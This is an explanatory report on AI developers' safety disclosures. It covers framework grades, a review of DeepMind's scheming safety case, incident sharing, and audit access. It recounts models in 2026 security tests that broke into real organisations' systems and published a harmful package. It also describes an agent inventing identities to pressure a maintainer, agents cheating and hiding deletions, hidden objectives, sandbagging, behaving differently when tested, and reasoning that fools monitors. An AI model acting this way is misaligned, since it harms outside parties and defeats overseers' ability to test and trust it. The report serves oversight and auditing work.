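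Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a standard borrowed from nuclear power may be too strict for a field this young, so they also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. On governance, which covers matters such as who decides and who audits, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. On analysing and evaluating risk, it would score only 39%. So companies could write much clearer rules about responsibility now, but they may need better methods before they can measure the risks.

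The grades cover what companies wrote down, not whether they followed it or whether the measures work. A company with vague rules could be careful in practice, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because they could not tell from its framework what careful conduct would involve.

Companies also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. If a company does not publish a list of its changes and the reasons for them, readers cannot easily tell whether it is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment.

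### Grading whole companies

Two well-known indices cover more ground but are harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a project of researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power used in training.

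Part of that steep drop comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. The new companies cannot account for the lower scores of those already in the index, such as Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). Stricter indicators may explain some of those declines, but the published averages do not show how much.

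Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritize it, and less on industry-wide incentives. If that is right, the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described is happening only weakly, or not at all, among AI developers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai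 and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

These grades help readers compare companies but do little to verify what the companies claim. The Future of Life Institute states that it cannot check individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing companies that do little about risk from those that disclose little. Some indicators measure neither of these things. For example, a company's grade for sharing information can depend on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A reader checking whether a given claim is true would learn more from the evidence sheets attached to the index than from the grades.

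Developers publish even less about AI agents. The AI Agent Index, led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge, covers 30 of them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers publish a system card for the agent itself in only four cases. They provide no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside tests for 23. Someone who wanted to know whether an email assistant obeys hidden instructions would usually find nothing relevant to read, no matter how much the developer of the underlying model had published.

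Companies could also fill in forms just to raise scores like these. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting AI test results in a uniform way, warns that developers may offer a high completeness score as proof of good testing, when it reflects only good documentation. The most useful checklist entries are therefore those that help readers spot a weak test, such as an example question or the exact prompts.

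### Models at work inside the company

Most of these studies concern models that the public can use. Developers also use their models on their own code, training data and safety tests, sometimes well before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) reports conflicting answers from companies that the institute surveyed about this practice. One answer was that outside safety tests came before broad internal use, another was that they came after it, and a third was that only some of them came before it.

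In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose what companies should report about such models, including publicly available ones that the developer also uses for sensitive work. The paper also collects examples, though not a count, of what companies had disclosed by 2026. These go further than anything in the spring 2025 cards that Reed and colleagues examined. Anthropic reported that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its model Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company during the later stages of development. It also published detailed test results for the model before releasing it. OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

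Most of the details that Charnock and colleagues still ask for are quantities: how long models work without human direction, how hard the company has tried to fool its own monitoring, and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews. Without that last figure, a company could truthfully say "people oversee our agents" even if its experts read only one change in a hundred. Internal work unconnected to a release may also never appear in a system card, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

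They concede that outsiders could hardly confirm such a report without access to the models and the systems around them, and that a developer could understate the risks. For this reason, the evaluation organisation METR used non-public material from companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Other signs of improvement in 2026 are uneven. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI with a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. It also found that five companies had published new or fuller safety frameworks, but that four of the five had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, found that between 2025 and 2026 leading organisations made significant progress in sharing how people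 use AI systems and moderate progress in reporting incidents. The rest of the field made limited progress on both. These findings do not show whether the newer system cards now state what result would have counted as unsafe.

### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has published a fuller safety argument than most developers. In May 2025 it released a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. It later cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The safety case therefore doesn't need to prove that the model has good intentions, which nobody knows how to do.

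The argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and how people are using and watching it) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, they rule out severe harm from misalignment, so a critic has to dispute one of them. Google DeepMind based the second premise on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

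*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes how six outsiders reviewed the safety case. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. The reviewers worked from public documents, except that Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a method built on the notation of claims, arguments and evidence. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the definitions and the logic, independently worked out how the system could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own work.

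The reviewers first found that they could not tell exactly what Google DeepMind was claiming, because the safety case does not define severe harm. In another paper, the company had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", excluded harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold, counting harm as severe if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

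It was also unclear whether the claim concerned the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and monitoring. The reviewers drew up a plausible version of the full system with 11 components and found that the company's tests covered only one, the model itself. The other components could matter because a model that knows little about its situation might get the missing knowledge from its instructions or stored notes. The paper did not define "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The possible damage differs greatly between the two.

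The sharpest criticism concerns the need for stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill at hiding. The reviewers answered with two well-known accidents in which a faulty software change got past ordinary controls and caused severe harm, though nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

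The strength of these counterexamples depends on the missing definition. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so by their standard it was not a severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage exceeded that threshold, but Google DeepMind could say that it did not significantly harm humanity. The company could also object that both cases were accidents, and that people look harder for sabotage than for mistakes. That objection seems weaker, since a model could make a harmful change that looks like a mistake. At the very least, the premise needs more support than it received. Google DeepMind labelled its evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees.

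They were less severe about the tests. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks the company had designed, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same verdicts for situational awareness. Support for the broader claims was weaker partly because the company offered no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

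The reviewers could not answer several other questions from public material. They could not tell which teams used the model, who checked its work or how quickly someone could stop it. The company had published neither a systematic list of hazards nor an estimate of the remaining risk, so the reviewers did not know whether it had either. They also could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a piece of research. They judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, so if it was never meant to support one, some of their complaints about missing engineering documents are too harsh. They did call the safety case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

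The review is good evidence for part of the 2020 thesis. The reviewers could identify the exact premise they rejected because Google DeepMind had published the structure of its argument, its tests and many of its own doubts, including that a model might act too fast for human overseers. Public records of the two accidents also helped. Neither accident involved a frontier model, but outsiders could use them to challenge a general premise about oversight without access to Google.

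They could not tell from that kind of knowledge how oversight at Google actually works. They could show that the company had not supported its claim, but not that the claim was false. They spent much of their time reconstructing things the company may already have had, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it could cause harm. With closer contact, they write, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

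## Do shared incident reports lead to better questions?

Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could cite the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents because the damage was public. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's undesired or unexpected behaviour caused or could have caused harm. Many such events are seen only by a company's employees and recorded only in its logs, so the public hears of them only if someone who knows decides to speak.

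A developer usually has little reason to publish reports of its own incidents. Suppose twelve developers each have one incident a year. A developer that publishes a report loses 10 units through embarrassment, legal risk and staff time, while each of the other eleven gains 3 units from the warning about a fault they may share. If all twelve publish, each loses 10 units and gains 33, for a net gain of 23. But a developer that keeps quiet while the others publish gains the full 33. Each does better by keeping quiet whatever the others do, so none publishes and none benefits. The numbers are invented, but Brundage and colleagues described the same pattern in 2020.

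Developers may find some incidents easier to admit than others. A model that breaks into a company embarrasses its developer but also shows how capable the model is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the analyst Chirag Mehta mocking one such announcement as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." If he is even partly right, developers will report impressive failures more readily than mundane ones, such as a safety filter that someone forgot to switch on.

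### Where reports go

The 2020 paper proposed infrastructure to make incidents easier to share. A neutral third party would collect incident reports from companies under non-disclosure agreements and remove identifying details. The anonymized reports would go into an online database with protection for private entries, and dedicated researchers would search it for patterns.

Public collections of AI incident reports now exist. The AI Incident Database, which began as a project of Partnership on AI, passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Editors compile it largely from press reports. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the world's news. Both collections reflect what journalists cover, and journalists write more about famous companies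 and visible victims than about a failed test in a laboratory. A rising count could mean more failures, more use of AI or more reporters covering it.

Comparing a list of risks with such records can still reveal kinds of failure missing from the list, provided that someone has reported a case. For *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues tested their list against 300 recorded incidents.

Confidential channels for sharing incidents are newer. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a scheme for sharing anonymised AI incidents in 2024. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. This agreement may help developers question their own systems, but it does little to help outsiders question the developers, because outsiders cannot see what the members share.

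### What aviation has that AI lacks

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency NASA has run since 1976, exists to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details, and its analysts look for patterns and alert whoever can fix the problem. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, pays for the system but does not learn who reported. It also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

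Aviation's voluntary reporting system is close to what Brundage and colleagues wanted, but much of it would be hard to copy. Pilots who report incidents get protection from penalties in return. AI developers seldom face a penalty for a near miss, so a regulator has little to waive. Anonymity is also easier to preserve among many thousands of pilots than among a handful of frontier developers, whose models, test partners and release dates are widely known. Aviation also doesn't rely on voluntary reports for its worst accidents, because government investigators have legal powers to examine wreckage and recordings.

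A developer that has kept the records of an AI incident can restart the model from a chosen moment, change its input and check whether it behaves differently. This is an advantage over aviation, where nobody can fly the TWA approach again with one instruction changed.

### The security-test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden information. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Irregular, a security company, ran such exercises for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

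Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, was the first to disclose the incident. It reported an AI-driven intrusion into its systems in mid-July, going by the dates in Beardslee's *Episode II*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This first account was incomplete. Ten days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more affected organisations.

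OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which the model got into a real organisation's systems. In all three, the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up Irregular's test environment had left access open. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

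On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's exercises and got into a real website. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 4 August, together with a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had found models acting against real people and organisations during one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* described that case the same day. Irregular's misconfiguration played no part in it, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access.

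Meta confirmed an incident on 5 August, after the technology news site The Information reported it. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), which carries CNN's report, quotes Irregular as saying the cause was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta promised to issue a report after its investigation.

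Google was the last developer to disclose. On 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the incidents, it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), so Google had known for about seven weeks. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had felt the incidents did not require public disclosure.

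### Did one disclosure lead to the next?

| Case | How it came to light | How the public learned | Role of an earlier disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic searched its records from 23 July | Anthropic's post, 30 July | OpenAI's announcement prompted the search |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI's post, 4 August | Probably indirect, through Anthropic's notice to Irregular |
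| Meta | Irregular told Meta in late July | Press report, which Meta confirmed on 5 August | Probably the same |
| Google | Irregular told Google in late July | Press report, which Google confirmed on 18 September | Probably the same |
| UK test | The institute's security monitoring, 28 July | The institute's report, 4 August | No sign of any |

Anthropic's case is the clearest. The company says that OpenAI's announcement prompted its review, which began two days later. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Without the review, these incidents might never have been discovered, and a database built from press reports would have missed them.

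Irregular notified the other three developers, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic states that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection until Anthropic's review. Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July and notified OpenAI two days later. Anthropic's private message therefore very probably started the search that found the other cases, although Irregular has not published the steps in between. Anthropic's public appeal for reviews cannot have led OpenAI to its case, because Irregular had told OpenAI the day before. The appeal probably made little difference to Meta and Google, which also heard from Irregular around then.

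A contractor thus did, without planning to, what Brundage and colleagues wanted a neutral third party to do. It could see across all four companies because they were its customers. But it was hardly neutral, because its own test environment was partly at fault and the companies that needed warning were paying it.

The UK test shows that a warning does not always prevent another incident. The institute started its evaluation on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, with internet access switched on. Its own monitoring detected the activity three days later, and the institute contained it within about an hour of discovery. Its case came after OpenAI's, but nothing suggests that one led to the other.

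Public disclosure may have mattered more for the questions it let outsiders ask. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four laboratories losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a story about managing a supplier. Nobody could have known from OpenAI's first announcement which of these had happened. Once several companies had named Irregular, the obvious question for a journalist was whether its remaining customers had been affected too. It is not known whether the Wall Street Journal found Google's case this way.

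Comparing the reports also shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a case in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company or website, which looks like bad luck in any single report. Readers who notice the pattern can ask any developer whether anyone checked the names in its exercises, and whether anyone tried to reach the internet from inside an exercise before the model did. Both questions are easy to answer, and few people would have thought to ask them in June.

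### When the first explanation was wrong

The explanation in an incident report is often weaker than the facts. In July, Anthropic judged its cybersecurity incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of the exercise. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

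For the second assessment, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. Clearer evidence that the setting was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack unprompted once it recognised that the target was real, which the July report counted in its favour, but in the reruns it usually continued. Anthropic now describes two faults: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

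Given that result, a reader of Anthropic's assessment would want to ask Google how often Gemini stops when someone reruns the same test. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini "acted appropriately" because it stopped in all three cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), a secondhand account of reporting by The Verge. Three stops in three incidents are some evidence of restraint, but a model that stops only 60% of the time would stop in all three about one time in five.

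Google stayed silent because it did not regard the episode as misalignment. It may be right, but Anthropic took about six weeks and a series of experiments to reverse its own first answer to the same question. If developers report only the episodes they class as misalignment, outsiders cannot examine how they classified the rest.

Explanations of the UK test also changed. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Only two of the actions were by OpenAI's model. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure someone who could approve it. Cyber Daily reported that in August the institute partly blamed its own set-up, because the tasks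 had no apparent solution and the testers had not thought it necessary to forbid such conduct explicitly.

On 23 October AISI published a closer study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In replays of the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often when the testers told it the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Confusion about what was real therefore cannot fully explain the attacks.

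Anthropic's own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, appeared the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In August the institute had called it only "potentially deceptive". The replays are better evidence than Anthropic's description because another tester could repeat them. But the description is an admission by the company with the most reason to blame the test, so Anthropic can't easily argue later that the model did nothing wrong.

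### What a list of incidents leaves out

Even a long list of incidents cannot show that it is complete. By the end of August, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion and the two outside tests, so a reader might reasonably have concluded that it reported such incidents. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

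Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI wrote it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents. The company promised a framework within weeks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a voluntary framework has its limits and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

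A developer can also miss incidents while honestly looking for them. Anthropic's July search missed a set of test records that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

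Spot checks by an outsider would be a poor substitute for shared incident reports. The three incidents in the July report involved six runs out of 141,006, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of them. Anthropic found them within a day because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look for internet access. This case supports the 2020 argument well, since knowing about the risk made an almost hopeless search practical.

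Software that reads millions of records can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested a new monitor that examines models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. A second search can help estimate how many incidents the first one missed, if the two are independent. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents in its logs and an outside team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The outside team found half of the developer's incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, there were 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so both searches missed about five.

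The estimate is too low when both searches miss the same kind of case. The near-perfect agreement between Anthropic's two searches is only limited evidence that they missed few incidents, because the company ran both and already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second. An outside team could also plant invented incidents in the logs and count how many the developer's search finds.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information with it. This gives METR far more access than readers of a public report have, but it would still need to know that it had received all the records. The first search missed the fourth incident because nobody had looked in the right files. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem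 by comparing a company's books with its bank statements. An outside reviewer of AI tests could compare the developer's list of runs with the hosting firm's records and ask about every run that appears in only one.

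## How much access does an outside checker need?

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, and can find large differences between models without seeing private records. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes the results of 17 safety tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Overall, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

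Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but readers then have to trust the company's judgement of what counts as cheating, which can be hard to settle. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 through a different set of cheating tests. In the few positive results, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Its account seemed honest, so these results at first looked like mistakes by the automated graders. Automated graders also miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates its monitor finds as lower bounds.

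### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them. If the model complied with 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

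With a limit of 1%, a model that receives ten million such requests a day could still fail 100,000 times a day. It might also never fail, since 300 refusals are consistent with either rate. To lower the limit to 100 failures a day, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation holds only for requests like those in the test, and repeating one situation doesn't test the agent in others. Suppose an agent always cheats in 4% of the situations it might meet and never in the rest. A tester who picks 25 situations at random has a 36% chance (0.96²⁵) of picking none where it cheats, however many times she repeats each.

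Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, and they can try again after a refusal. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants broke models' safeguards in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. Only about a quarter of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, so the average across all of them understates what the skilled ones can do.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

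A black-box tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. This is a fair way to test a product as customers use it, but a tester who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because a thief or the developer's own staff might use the model without the filter.

Grey-box access adds some internals or documents. A developer might let the tester turn off the filters, read reasoning that it hides from customers, or see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Those probabilities can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model starts to comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this, whereas a tester who can see the probabilities can estimate almost immediately how often the model produces those opening words.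 The tester would still have to check what follows, because a model can begin "Certainly" and then refuse.

Permission to retrain a copy of the model is also useful. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Retraining on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. A tester who could only send prompts might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

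With white-box access, the checker gets the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can record its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). She can calculate which changes to a prompt would be most likely to break a safeguard, instead of guessing. She can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the activations. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also describe an experiment on reasoning models in which the internal signal for refusing dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the answer began, and nothing in the output would have revealed the drop.

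Even a probe this accurate produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. A reviewer would have only about a hundredth of the answers to read, but would still have to decide each case. The probe also has to learn from known examples of deception, so it may miss kinds that look different inside the model.

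Weights do not show what a company did. A checker with complete access to a model but no documents could not find out whether anyone had ignored a bad test result, while one who had read every internal email but never touched the model could not tell whether the test was any good. The access a checker needs therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | What could refute it | What it would take to support it |
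|---|---|---|
| "The model solves these tasks" | Black-box tests | Black-box tests |
| "The safeguards block these requests" | One success by a black-box tester | Many skilled attacks, preferably with knowledge of how the safeguards work |
| "We ran this test before release" | The company's records or its staff | Complete records, checked against another source |
| "The model has no hidden objective" | Behaviour that gives the objective away, or signs of it inside the model | Several kinds of evidence, including white-box evidence, and even then without certainty |

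### A search for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the last of these claims in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a secret aim and asked teams with different access to the model to find that aim.

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit other flaws that it had only read about. It had therefore learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Further training taught it not to admit this aim.

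Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, a white-box technique that breaks a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

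The result is consistent with the idea that deeper access helps, but one failure by one team is weak evidence, since that team may have been unlucky. The same three teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show how much each helped. The data also included documents about the flaws the model exploited, and a hidden objective that arose by accident would probably leave no such evidence. The teams didn't have to examine a model without a hidden objective, so the game doesn't show how often they would have wrongly reported one.

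Some of the necessary access was also surprisingly limited. Marks and colleagues found that their model revealed its secret when they had it write the user's side of the conversation, but not when it wrote as the assistant. A tester can do this without the model's weights, but needs an interface that allows it, which ordinary chat products don't provide.

In a follow-up, *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Several tools that worked well on their own did little to help the agent. Deeper access may be worth much less to a checker who is not skilled at using it, and results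 from an AI agent in early 2026 may not apply to a team of specialists. Models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations were also harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it to. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it can make the model's behaviour in a test unrepresentative of its usual behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them only because engineers had written special software to make them do so.

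In 96% of AISI's test runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. AISI's own account, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

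A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, and Anthropic tried to measure from inside the model whether it does act. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with white-box tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how clearly the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The connection was clear enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the system card barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only that awareness of a test influenced the model cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

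Two experiments were designed to measure the effect. peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. The rate dropped to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

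In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

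These findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned both a test and what it measured, and the second detail may have caused the change. If so, a tester should worry less about whether a model suspects a test and more about whether it can guess the right answer. Evaluation awareness would then distort results in either direction, and a developer couldn't correct for it by always assuming that the model is worse than it looks.

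Counting how often a model mentions being tested also doesn't show how often it detects a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have detected tests less often, or it may have detected them just as often but mentioned them less.

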